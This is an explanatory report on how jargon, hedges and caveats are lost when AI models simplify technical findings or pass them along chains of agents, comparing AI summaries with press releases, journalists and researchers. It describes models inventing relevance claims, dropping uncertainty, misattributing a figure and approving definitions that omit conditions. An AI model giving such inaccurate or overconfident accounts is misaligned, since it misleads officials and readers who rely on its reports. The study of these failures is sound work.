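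A reader can also give a word the meaning it has in another field. Suppose a hiring test predicts applicants' job performance. It scores everyone in group A 5 points too high and everyone in group B 5 points too low. The groups are the same size, so the average error is zero, and a statistician could call the predictions unbiased across all applicants. To a lawyer, "unbiased" means fair, but this test marks down every applicant in group B. In machine learning, a "bias" can also be a constant that a neural network adds in its calculations, so removing the "bias terms" has nothing to do with fairness. A model explaining the statistician's report to a court should write that the errors averaged zero instead of calling the predictions unbiased. Models can make this kind of mistake too, as when Mixtral mistook an abbreviation from aeroacoustics for one from mathematics.

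A simpler word can leave out a condition that the technical term includes. In engineering, *standby redundancy* means having a spare part that stays off until the main part fails. A model might tell an official that a cooling system has a "backup pump", which could also describe a second pump that runs all the time. The difference matters because a standby pump may fail to start. If the main pump fails once a year and the standby fails to start one time in 50, the plant will lose cooling about once every 50 years. An official who doesn't know that the pump is normally off has no reason to ask how often operators test it.

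### Where the double meanings are

Climate scientists have cataloged words that the public misreads. Richard Somerville and Susan Joy Hassol published a table of 13 in Physics Today (2011), including these:

| Term | Public meaning | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Hunch, speculation | Scientific understanding |
| Uncertainty | Ignorance | Range |
| Bias | Distortion, political motive | Offset from an observation |
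| Positive feedback | Good response, praise | Vicious cycle, self-reinforcing cycle |
| Anomaly | Abnormal occurrence | Change from long-term average |

"Significant" is not in the table, but it appears along with "model" and "risk" in a longer collection, *Susan Joy Hassol's list of words that mean different things to scientists*. Somerville and Hassol gathered their examples over years of working with scientists, so the table doesn't show how often people misread each word.

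Replacing a technical term with an everyday phrase can also change the meaning. A positive feedback amplifies a change in either direction. For example, warming melts ice, which exposes darker ground that absorbs more heat, while cooling spreads ice, which reflects more sunlight. "Self-reinforcing cycle" covers both cases, but "vicious cycle" implies that the result is bad.

University of Southern California researchers interviewed members of the public about eight terms from IPCC reports, according to USC Dornsife's *Climate change challenge*. "Mitigation" was among the hardest to understand. People often interpreted terms by their meanings outside climate science. Seeing a term in a sentence did not always help, because the sentences were complicated too. An AI model that keeps a technical term and relies on context to explain it could fail in the same way.

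*Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) measured double meanings across the sciences, using 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields. For each of 4,407 common words, the researchers took 1,000 uses and had a language model suggest five substitutes for each use. They grouped substitutes that tended to appear together and counted each group as one sense. For "bass", the names of fish would form one group and musical words another.

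They then scored how closely each sense *s* belongs to a field *f*:

score = log(P(s|f) / P(s)) / −log P(s, f)

Here P(s|f) is the sense's share of words in the field, P(s) is its share of words overall, and P(s, f) is the chance that a randomly chosen word comes from the field and has that sense. A score of 1 means a perfect association, and 0 means none. For example, if a sense makes up 1 in 1,000 words in a field but 1 in 50,000 overall, and the field supplies 1% of the text, the score is log 50 / −log 0.00001, or about 0.34.

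"Bias" had a distinct sense in each of several fields. The model's top substitute for it was "skew" in statistics, "charge" in optoelectronics, "preference" in cognitive psychology and "error" in climatology. Counting words alone would miss many such cases. In stereochemistry, the study of how molecules are arranged in space, "attack" scores slightly below zero as a word, but 0.18 in the sense of one atom or molecule adding to another. The method detects differences in use, which are not always differences in meaning. For example, it picked out "title" in stereochemistry, where chemists write "title compound" for the substance named in a paper's title.

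Biology stood out for its unusual words, while mathematics, technology, physics and economics more often used common words in special senses. Outsiders may so have more trouble with economics than they realize. They will notice that they don't know what a "treg" is (a type of immune cell), but they may not notice that economists use "liquid" to mean easy to turn into cash. *The TouCAN Codebook*, a guide to classifying misunderstandings between doctors and patients, also distinguishes technical jargon from everyday words that have a medical sense. In the conversations its developers studied, the speakers always cleared up misunderstandings over technical jargon.

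In 13 of the 19 broad fields that Lucy and colleagues examined, abstracts that used more words in specialized senses had less reach across disciplines, judging by who cited them. This is only an association, since a paper on a narrow topic would probably use more specialized language and interest fewer outsiders anyway.

Nobody seems to have similarly measured how officials understand terms from AI research such as "alignment", "deception" and "hallucination". Even researchers use "hallucination" in more than one sense.

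### Working together without shared meanings

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that some terms change meaning when one theory replaces another. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the sun and the moon as planets, but not Earth. Afterward they counted Earth, but not the sun or the moon. Accepting that Earth is a planet therefore meant changing the category as well as learning a new fact about Earth. Kuhn called such theories *incommensurable*, meaning that no common language can express both without loss.

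The philosopher Donald Davidson objected that Kuhn described the old theories well in modern English. Kuhn replied in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) that he was teaching readers the old terms, not translating them. No modern word can replace "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, but a modern chemist can learn how earlier chemists used it. Kuhn also limited his claim to small groups of connected terms. If he is right, some terms have no simple synonym, and a model asked for one will need to teach the term in a few sentences instead.

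Disciplines routinely work together despite such gaps. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison compared physics to a *trading zone*, where two peoples exchange goods without agreeing on what the goods mean. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers view the same particle or device differently, but they develop simplified shared languages that let them agree on what to hand over and how to use it. During the Second World War, physicists and engineers built radar together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned to present his results as equivalent electrical circuits, which engineers could use without understanding the field theory behind them.

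Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989). A *boundary object* is something that different groups use in their own ways but still recognize as the same thing. To a trapper, a dead animal might be worth a fee. To the museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, it was evidence of how environments shape evolution. The specimen was useful to both because collectors followed Grinnell's rules for recording where and when they had found it. The trapper didn't need to understand the theory, but without those records the specimen would have been of little use to Grinnell.

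These cases suggest that people can cooperate if they agree on the few details that affect what each of them does. An official and an engineer don't need the same concept of redundancy if both know that the second pump is off until the first one fails, and that someone has to test it. A summary that reduces this to "backup pump" leaves out the details they both need.

Both histories are about collaborations that worked, so they don't show how often partial understanding is enough. The collaborators also dealt with one another repeatedly and could correct mistakes, whereas someone who reads a single AI summary may never discover a mistake in it. *Reciprocal Collaboration* (2026), a paper on research teams that combine AI with other disciplines, recommends discussing terms at the start of a project. Its example is "tool", which computing researchers tend to understand as a piece of software.

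### Can models pick the right sense?

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) is the closest test of whether models confuse two senses of a word. Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked multiple-choice questions that depended on what a term meant in that setting. The table shows how often two models answered wrongly without seeing the definitions.

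| Type of term | GPT-6-astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

The models did much worse on redefined common words than on invented ones, perhaps because the familiar meaning pulled them toward a wrong answer.

On a separate set of 1,244 questions that stated a term's new meaning, GPT-6-astra followed the definition 99.8% of the time. Giving DeepSeek the source's definitions raised its accuracy on the invented vocabularies from 70% to 97%. When DeepSeek wrote its own explanation of each term first, its accuracy was only 71%, because the explanations corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong. Asking a model to define its terms is therefore a poor substitute for giving it the source's glossary.

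Real documents were harder. Across 1,500 questions about contracts, giving GPT-5.6-terra the definitions of terms raised its accuracy only from 79% to 84%. Some definitions depend on other parts of a contract, and in one case the answer was in a blacked-out exhibit. The definition did help with a distribution contract that required the distributor to report misuse of the "Trademarks", defined as only the names listed in an exhibit. The model answered correctly whether the distributor had to report misuse of a similar but unlisted name only when it was given that definition.

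Asking again offers little protection against errors. When DeepSeek answered the vocabulary questions ten more times, it repeated 41% of its original errors identically every time. Its stated confidence did not indicate which of its answers about redefined words were wrong. Many AI systems also search a long document and give the model only a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

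Language models also wrote most of the questions and answer keys. When two models checked 20 questions from each set, both agreed with the answer key on 18 of the vocabulary questions but only 13 of the contract questions, so the contract results may partly reflect faulty questions. Choosing an answer is different from writing an explanation, so these error rates don't show how often a summary would mislead someone.

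Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on medical terms from patient records. The model chose the correct definition from five options 76.1% of the time. When asked whether a term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand, it was right only 58.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It sometimes failed to label everyday words with a clinical meaning as jargon. A version with extra medical training did worse on both tasks, and on the second this was mostly because it labeled too many ordinary words as jargon.

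The 58.8% figure probably makes the model look worse than it is. Experts had originally marked all the terms as hard for people with little education. The researchers then relabeled some as "not jargon" because their medical definitions resembled everyday ones. When the model still called one of those terms difficult, it may have been right that these readers would struggle with it.

### Noticing a missing condition

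*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tests whether models notice when a definition has lost a condition. The researchers altered each of 4,618 definitions from an international standard, either by deleting a phrase or by swapping in related but wrong words. They then asked models whether each original and each altered version was correct.

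| Model | Altered definitions rejected | Correct definitions rejected | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.0% | 25.4% | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.4% | 62.2% | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 96.1% | 66.8% | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 89.6% | 67.1% | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 77.8% | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 96.2% | 83.7% | 12.5 |

Five of the six models also rejected most of the correct definitions, so their high scores on altered definitions mean little on their own. The last column, calculated by subtraction, better measures whether a model could tell good definitions from bad ones. Opus 4.6 did best on it, even though it caught the fewest altered definitions.

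Every model missed deleted phrases more often than swapped words. Opus 4.6 caught 83.2% of the swaps but 48.4% of the deletions. One altered definition of standby redundancy left out the condition that the failure must occur in a primary part. GPT-5.2 accepted the definition and included the missing condition in its explanation, without noting that the definition had omitted it.

A person who already knows the subject might do the same. But it is a problem if a developer uses one model to check another's simplified text, because the checker may fill in a missing condition from its own knowledge and approve a sentence that will mislead readers who lack that knowledge. Some deletions were minor enough that accepting the shorter definition was reasonable, so the 48.4% figure may understate how well Opus 4.6 would notice a serious omission.

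### Explaining terms to a particular reader

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), a randomized study of 4,563 people by researchers at Google, found evidence that AI simplification can help people understand texts on subjects such as medicine, law and aerospace. Participants read original or AI-simplified texts, then answered questions about them. The results held whether or not participants could look back at the text.

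A single explanation won't suit everyone, even within one discipline. *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2023) had 11 computer scientists rate how well they knew 956 terms from 100 abstracts, mostly in other fields. All 11 agreed on whether they knew a term for only 19% of the terms. GPT-4's predictions of which terms a person would know were most accurate when it was given some of that person's own papers. *Explain Less, Understand More* (2025) did better than GPT-4 with smaller open models, using only 10% of the labeled data.

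In a preliminary study, Guo and colleagues gave ten computer scientists abstracts that a model had rewritten for their backgrounds. The scientists preferred the tailored version in 9 of 10 cases for medicine, but in only 5 of 10 for linguistics or psychology, which were closer to their own work. They also liked being told how a paper related to their research, but the model had usually made up those connections. An invented connection could easily lead readers to interpret a term as their own field uses it instead of as the author meant it.

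*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured understanding as well as preference. Fifty laypeople each read three expert-written plain-language summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they questioned a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 and then read an AI summary tailored to what they had asked. Their average comprehension score was 9.83 with the tailored summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones. Twenty-seven participants did better with the tailored summaries and 13 did worse.

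The tailoring may not explain the gain. Participants always read the expert summaries first, and asking questions may have helped them whatever the summary contained. They also rated the tailored summaries higher, but their ratings did not correspond to how much they had understood.

When GPT-5.2 tailored its summaries to a profile of the reader, they met 55% of the reader's requests for definitions, background or examples, up from 33% without the profile. The share of claims that the source supported fell only slightly, from 97.6% to 95.2%, but the share of added explanations that an automated check could confirm fell from 64% to 51%. The check used only five excerpts from the medical literature for each claim, so many of the unconfirmed explanations may have been true. Still, newcomers learn what a term means from these added explanations, and comparing the summary with its source can't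 show whether they are right.

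## What happens when one AI passes a finding to another?

When one AI passes a finding to another, hedges, quotations and attributions tend to disappear within the first few steps, while place names and sums of money last. In the most detailed experiment, overconfident texts became more cautious, so findings don't simply sound surer at each step. That experiment used artificial chains far longer than most real ones, and the amount lost depends heavily on the models' instructions.

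### Why chains arise

Suppose an official asks an AI system whether a new filter removes lead from drinking water. One agent reads forty papers and takes notes, a second merges the notes, and a third writes a two-page brief without ever seeing the papers.

Developers split work this way partly because a model tends to make more mistakes as the text it handles gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the trade-off. An agent that starts from a short summary has less text to handle, but it can fail because the summary left something out.

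Anthropic's Claude Research is a real system of this kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that plans the search and starts several other agents to search in parallel. According to Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System*, these other agents condense what they find before passing it to the lead agent.

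Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that doubt is easy to lose when one AI passes a finding to another. A model can pass on the same sentence whether it barely or strongly favors an answer, so the next model can't tell which was the case.

### One news article, a hundred steps

For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 details in it. They gave the article to Gemini 3.0 Flash with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the article, received its message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times.

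About 9 of the 26 details remained after 20 steps, and 8.8 on average after 100. The text shrank to about 50 words. Asking the model at the end to present the message to a human reader restored almost none of the missing details, because they were no longer in its input.

The table shows which details lasted. The half-life is the number of steps after which half of the details of that kind were gone.

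| Kind of detail | Left after 100 steps | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | Over 100 steps |
| Sum of money, quantities | More than half | Over 100 steps |
| Dates, vote count, people's names | 25–50% | 7–57 steps |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | Under 25% | 1–3 steps |
| Hedges, claims | Under 25% | 1 step |

Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that tentative claims reach the end of the chain without their hedges and so sound more certain. Their evidence for this is weak. They tracked only two hedges, "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns", and the second is closer to a report of the mayor's opinion. Claims and hedges also had the same half-life, so a hedge may often have disappeared along with the claim it qualified.

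One of the relayed versions attaches a figure to the wrong project. In the article, a councilman who opposed the plan predicted cost overruns and cited a 2019 parks project that had gone 40% over budget. The relayed version omits both him and the parks project, but lists "potential budget overruns of up to 40%" for the libraries. It also dates the start of the work to January 2024, a year that appears nowhere in the article. These errors don't fit Ghafouri and Ferrara's conclusion that chains delete information instead of replacing it. A count of surviving details would probably treat the 40% as preserved.

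### Half-lives and the plateau

If a hedge has a 50% chance of being lost at each step, it has a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) of surviving three steps. In the water-filter example, that is roughly the chance that a "may" in the original paper would reach the official's brief.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses the same kind of constant decay in a mathematical model of agents passing on a message. If each step preserves a fraction γ of the signal, γ^L is left after L steps. This assumes that no new evidence enters the chain. An agent that merges notes from several papers brings in new evidence, so a real chain can gain information at some steps and lose it at others.

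The library article did not lose a constant share of its details at each step. To fall from 26 details to 9 in 20 steps that way, a chain would have to keep about 94.8% of its remaining details each time. The table shows the counts that rate would produce.

| Step | Details left at a constant rate | Details left in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 |
| 20 | 9 | About 9 |
| 40 | 3.1 | About 9 |
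| 100 | 0.1 | 8.8 |

A mixture of fragile and durable details fits much better. Suppose 17 details have a half-life of two steps and the other 9 never disappear. After 20 steps, nearly all of the first group would be gone, and the total would stay at 9. The model may also run out of things to cut, because most of a 50-word message is important.

On either explanation, most of the damage happens in the early steps, so the experiment is more relevant to a real chain of three or four steps than its length suggests. The one-in-eight figure is still only a rough guide, because a half-life shows when half the hedges were gone but doesn't show how quickly the rest disappeared.

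### Certainty moves toward the middle

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging in tone from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores had shrunk from 4.8 points to 0.6.

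The four most hedged texts gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points, while the five most assertive lost between 1.3 and 2.6. So a chain can tone down an overconfident press release, but it would also make a carefully hedged finding sound more certain. An official who received one brief about a well-established result and another about a speculation might find them nearly the same in tone, and so lose a useful clue about which to rely on.

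The theory of iterated learning offers a possible explanation. It describes chains in which each learner learns from the one before, and it predicts that what they pass along will drift toward what the learners already expect. If a model's usual tone is moderately confident, both very tentative and very confident claims would end up sounding moderately confident.

### From a disagreement to a checklist

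Another text described three views on how organizations should handle personal data. One stressed the benefits of wide access, another the risks, and the third the effect on public trust. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. All the chains started from a text that acknowledged trade-offs, but only 59% of the final texts did.

The count of views may exaggerate the loss, because it could miss a view that a model had reworded. A view had to match at least two topic keywords to be counted. One relayed version still mentions service quality, privacy and trust, but it presents them as "three primary trade-offs" to manage and leaves out that people disagree about them. If the same happened to a scientific dispute, an overseer might not learn that there were experts on the other side to consult.

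Weaker arguments also lost more of their key terms when they shared a text with stronger ones. In texts with four arguments about a policy, the two more persuasive arguments kept an average of 25% of their key terms and the other two kept 14%. Most of that gap disappeared when each argument was sent alone. A valid but unexciting objection may therefore be more likely to get lost in a brief that covers many points than in a message of its own. Arguments for and against the policies survived about equally well, so the chains showed no consistent political slant.

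### What readers made of the relayed texts

For each type of content, about 200 people read either the original or a version that had been through the whole chain. On four factual questions about the library article, people who read the original answered 81% correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the relayed version.

The drop mostly reflects what was missing from the text. The relayed article left out the 35 new jobs and the councilman, and almost nobody answered the questions about them correctly. It did include the cost and the level of public support, which 78% and 88% of its readers got right. These readers also gave the article a lower rating on whether it had enough information to form an opinion (2.86 out of 7, against 3.49 for the original), so they seem to have partly noticed the gaps. Their support for the project was about the same.

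Average trust in the sweetener texts rose after an AI chain reworded them, from 3.56 to 4.30 out of 7 for a hedged text and from 3.19 to 4.36 for an assertive one. But the originals were oddly worded. The hedged one called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and the assertive one called their effect on weight "an irrefutable fact". Almost any sensible rewording might have raised trust, with or without an AI chain.

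The claim in the hedged text also changed. The original mentioned "scattered observations" and said that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". The relayed version cited "recent research" and said that people typically make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day. Readers put more trust in a finding that the source had never reported.

No participant took both tests on the same text, so the experiments do not show that a single relayed text can become more credible while readers learn less from it. The results also depend on which relayed versions the researchers chose to show, since another run of the same chain could have kept different facts.

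### Repeated paraphrasing and translation

In other experiments, the goal was to preserve the whole text instead of only its important parts. Belem and colleagues, who measured changes in certainty after a single rewrite, also had each of their five models paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared each version with the original sentence.

Most of the change in scientific findings came with the first paraphrase, and the rates then leveled off. For sentences from X-ray reports, though, the share that sounded more certain than the original kept rising. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain stayed roughly flat in every model.

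Even the rise to 40% is slower than it would be at a constant rate. If each step made a fifth of the sentences not yet affected sound more certain, about 67% would sound more certain after five steps.

The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings did, so the models had more to remove. This fits the sweetener experiment, where hedged texts also became more certain. Belem and colleagues did not compare the models with a chain of human writers, so the result does not show that people would have done better.

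In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was that a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 100 rounds, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. As with the 40% in the library article, the number remained after its original meaning was lost.

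When LLaMA 3.1 8B translated news, factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast with Thai as with French. When two models took turns translating through four other languages, only about 5% of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds. Translation adds a difficulty that an all-English chain doesn't have, and all the models were small and from 2024 or earlier. But the same models also lost facts steadily when they only rephrased English news, even though they were instructed to preserve the full meaning.

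### How much depends on the instruction

Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model for "the important parts", which encourages it to shorten the text every time. A developer who wanted to protect caveats would probably write a different instruction, so the study's 34% survival rate is a poor estimate for a real system. They also used one model at one setting, and made up most of the material it relayed.

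*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of studies that use language models to simulate human groups, provides direct evidence that the instruction matters. It reran an earlier telephone game with 15 agents, in which the prompt told each agent to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted from the original significantly faster. The rate of drift was not statistically distinguishable from that of chains told to be "as inaccurate as possible", although a real difference remains possible (p = 0.079).

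The paper also objects that agents without memory are a poor model of how people spread rumors. This objection applies less to AI systems, since many of them give each model only the previous model's message.

Other models show similar losses. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that all six models it tested lost something when they handed over rules they had worked out. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied messages between agents in 36 invented workplace scenarios. They used a scale from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all intact) to score how well two kinds of content survived: the facts needed for the next task, and phrases that limited how to treat those facts, such as "not confirmed" or "for the coordinator only".

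| Model | Limiting phrases, normal handoffs | Limiting phrases, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The study was about privacy, and only some of the limiting phrases were hedges. Still, it suggests that the survival order in the library experiment is not unique to Gemini, and that tight length limits cause much of the loss. When the researchers left out the limiting phrases, the agents added caution of their own in only 3 of 40 messages.

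Wang and colleagues also ran chains of three steps, closer to the length of the water-filter example. When each agent received the whole previous message, the limiting phrases declined only slightly after the first step, a change that could have been due to chance. When agents retrieved only part of the message, the survival score fell by a further 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek.

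## Are AI summaries worse than human ones?

Whether AI summaries are worse depends on who would otherwise write them. AI summaries overgeneralize more than digests that specialists write for doctors, and they seem to change how certain findings sound more often than science journalists do. But in a 2025 trial, assessors preferred ChatGPT-4o's plain-language summaries to the ones researchers had published. Human writers also often overstate findings. Long before chatbots, a third or more of British universities' health press releases made stronger claims than the papers they announced.

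### Exaggeration in press releases and news

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, and 668 news stories about the same research, with the original papers. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it gave more direct advice than the paper, made a stronger causal claim from observational data, or applied findings from animals or cells to people.

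Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015, in a paper also called *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. The table shows the share of relevant texts that were exaggerated.

| | Advice | Causal claims | Animal studies applied to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases, 2011 | 40% | 33% | 36% |
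| Press releases, 2014–15 | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| News after an exaggerated release, 2011 | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| News after other releases, 2011 | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| News after an exaggerated release, 2014–15 | 49% | 82% | 72% |
| News after other releases, 2014–15 | 60% | 16% | 9% |

News stories mostly exaggerated causal claims and animal studies when the university's press release had already exaggerated them. This doesn't prove that the releases misled the journalists, since a researcher could have made the same strong claim to both the press office and reporters.

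The link between releases and news disappeared for advice, perhaps because exaggerated advice is hard to define. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a press officer might sensibly add a warning not to eat too much, and the coders would count that as exaggeration. The causal scale was also strict, because even a change from "associated with" to "linked to" counted. Bratton and colleagues report that readers don't consistently distinguish such phrases. When researchers stopped counting these small changes, exaggeration rates fell, but the link remained.

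The evidence is mixed on whether exaggerated press releases get more news coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Releases with a caveat about a causal claim got coverage more often than those without one (69% against 51%), though few releases had caveats. However, a Dutch study found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

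In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) found broadly similar patterns in releases from journals. The human baseline can also improve. Animal studies were less often presented as human ones in 2014–15, probably because most of the universities had agreed to mention animal research openly. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report another improvement in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*.

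### Specialists and press officers

Peters and Chin-Yee compared three models with the specialists who write *NEJM Journal Watch*, a demanding standard, and found that the models overgeneralized much more. Apparently nobody has used Sumner and colleagues' method to score AI-written press releases. Doing so would show how AI compares with a university press office.

The closest test comes from the press team for the *Science* journals, which belong to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). For about a year from the end of 2023, the team had ChatGPT Plus summarize about 64 papers that its own writers had already covered. The team used three prompts, including one based on its press-summary template. The writers then rated whether the summaries were compelling and could go out to reporters. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, says in Grammar Girl's *What a 'Science'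 magazine experiment says about the future of AI* that average scores fell between 2 and 3 out of 5.

ChatGPT did best on review articles, in which a human expert had already interpreted the research. It did worse at supplying context for a new study, and it called so many findings "groundbreaking" that *Science*'s press team told it to stop. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*, Eisenstadt describes a paper that found a correlation between higher body-mass index in childhood and schizophrenia. ChatGPT's headline was "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". She says an editor would have had to read the paper's methods to catch the mistake.

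The writers knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were comparing them with their own work, so they may have judged harshly. Eisenstadt used this design because someone who hadn't covered the paper might not notice that a summary left out the sample size or didn't say the subjects were mice. That is a fair point, but it's impossible to tell from the scores whether the summaries had real faults or the writers preferred their own style.

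The test is also a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. It ended before the team could use reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the prompts included no examples of finished summaries.

### Journalists

Belem and colleagues had AI models rewrite findings in the style of *The New York Times*. Real news stories had covered the same findings, so the models can be roughly compared with journalists. Using the same AI judge for both, they found a change in certainty in 23.9% of the human-written news sentences, against 44.3% to 75.3% for the five models. The larger models they tried also changed certainty more often than the journalists did.

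Belem and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison. The models rewrote one sentence with no other context, while the journalists wrote whole stories, with their own editorial goals and perhaps more information. A reporter who had interviewed the researcher might have had good reason to sound more or less certain than the paper. Belem and colleagues therefore conclude only that the models are not simply reproducing the average level of distortion in science news. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentence and instructions.

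### Plain-language summaries

Many journals and research funders want a summary for readers without training in the subject, and researchers often write it themselves. AI summaries compare more favorably with this kind of human writing.

*ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 18 recent Cochrane reviews. ChatGPT-4o wrote a new summary from each review's abstract. Eleven laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group then rated the new and published summaries without knowing who had written them.

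The median readability score was 10 out of 10 for ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 8 for the researchers'. The assessors would have submitted 64% of the AI summaries as they stood, compared with 36% of the human ones. The two Cochrane editors judged that the AI summaries described the limits of the evidence well enough in 23 of 36 assessments, compared with 13 of 36 for the human summaries.

The prompt probably explains much of the apparent conflict between this result and the evidence that AI summaries drop limitations. The researchers based the prompt on Cochrane's guidance, which covers the limits of the evidence, and kept revising it because early versions led ChatGPT to invent, omit or alter content. A reader who just types "summarize this" shouldn't expect the same quality.

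The trial has other weaknesses. The two Cochrane editors were also co-authors of the study. Their ten-item checklist covered things such as the title, key messages and jargon, but not whether the summary overstated the review's findings. The study also did not test what readers had learned.

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found that readers understood human summaries better than AI ones. In the study, 150 people without medical training read summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts, written either by people or by GPT-4, an older model, which wrote six versions of each summary with different instructions. Readers gave the human and AI versions similar ratings for simplicity, coherence and faithfulness. But they answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human ones, even though standard readability formulas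 rated GPT-4's versions as easier.

The questions covered each study's purpose, methods and main results. Readers' recall of the text, which was tested separately, did not differ significantly between the human and AI versions. The researchers couldn't say what made the human summaries easier to understand.

An earlier study, *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024), found the opposite. Readers understood the science better from GPT-4's summaries than from the "significance statements" that researchers had written for the journal *PNAS*. But the human texts were a weaker standard in this study. Across 34,584 papers, the significance statements were only slightly simpler than the abstracts, and the journal wants them to suit a scientist from another field, not the general public.

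Markowitz also chose texts that favored AI in at least one experiment, on how readers perceived the scientists. He picked the five pairs out of 800 in which GPT-4 used more common words than the researchers by the widest margin. His results show that simple AI writing can beat complicated human writing, but not how often AI would beat a researcher who was trying to write simply.

Newer models may do better than GPT-4, but the evidence is limited. Readers in Chan and colleagues' 2026 study understood tailored summaries by GPT-5.2 slightly better than expert-written ones, though they could also question a chatbot first. The length of the summary also matters. In Lyu and Ke's study of one-line summaries, those written by researchers scored as slightly easier to read than the abstracts, while those from all five open models scored as harder.

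### When the alternative is no explanation

Professional medical writers spend more than 165 minutes on average on one plain-language summary, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. Using a language model cut drafting time by over 40%. Only 5.1% of leading health journals give authors written instructions for such summaries. So for many papers, the realistic alternative to an AI summary is the abstract or nothing.

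AI summaries are often easier to understand than the original abstract. In the large randomized study by Google researchers, people understood difficult texts better when a model had simplified them. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, readers from other technical fields usually found the AI versions easier to understand and judged them simpler in 70 of 92 cases.

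The AI versions lost some precision, though. For example, the model replaced "NP-hard", a formal term for problems at least as hard as a large class of other problems, with a more general phrase. That change helps readers who would otherwise have given up on the text, but an engineer choosing an algorithm could miss the fact they needed.

Some readers prefer a mixture of human and AI writing. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose abstracts written by people and edited by a model 45% of the time, compared with 27% to 28% each for purely human and purely AI-written ones. These preferences don't show that the edited abstracts were more faithful.

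### How people retold a study of overgeneralization

Peters and Chin-Yee's paper shows how a finding can change meaning even when AI isn't involved. Their abstract says that AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to contain broad generalizations, with an odds ratio of 4.85. But an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities, and the ratio of odds can be very different from the ratio of probabilities when an outcome is common.

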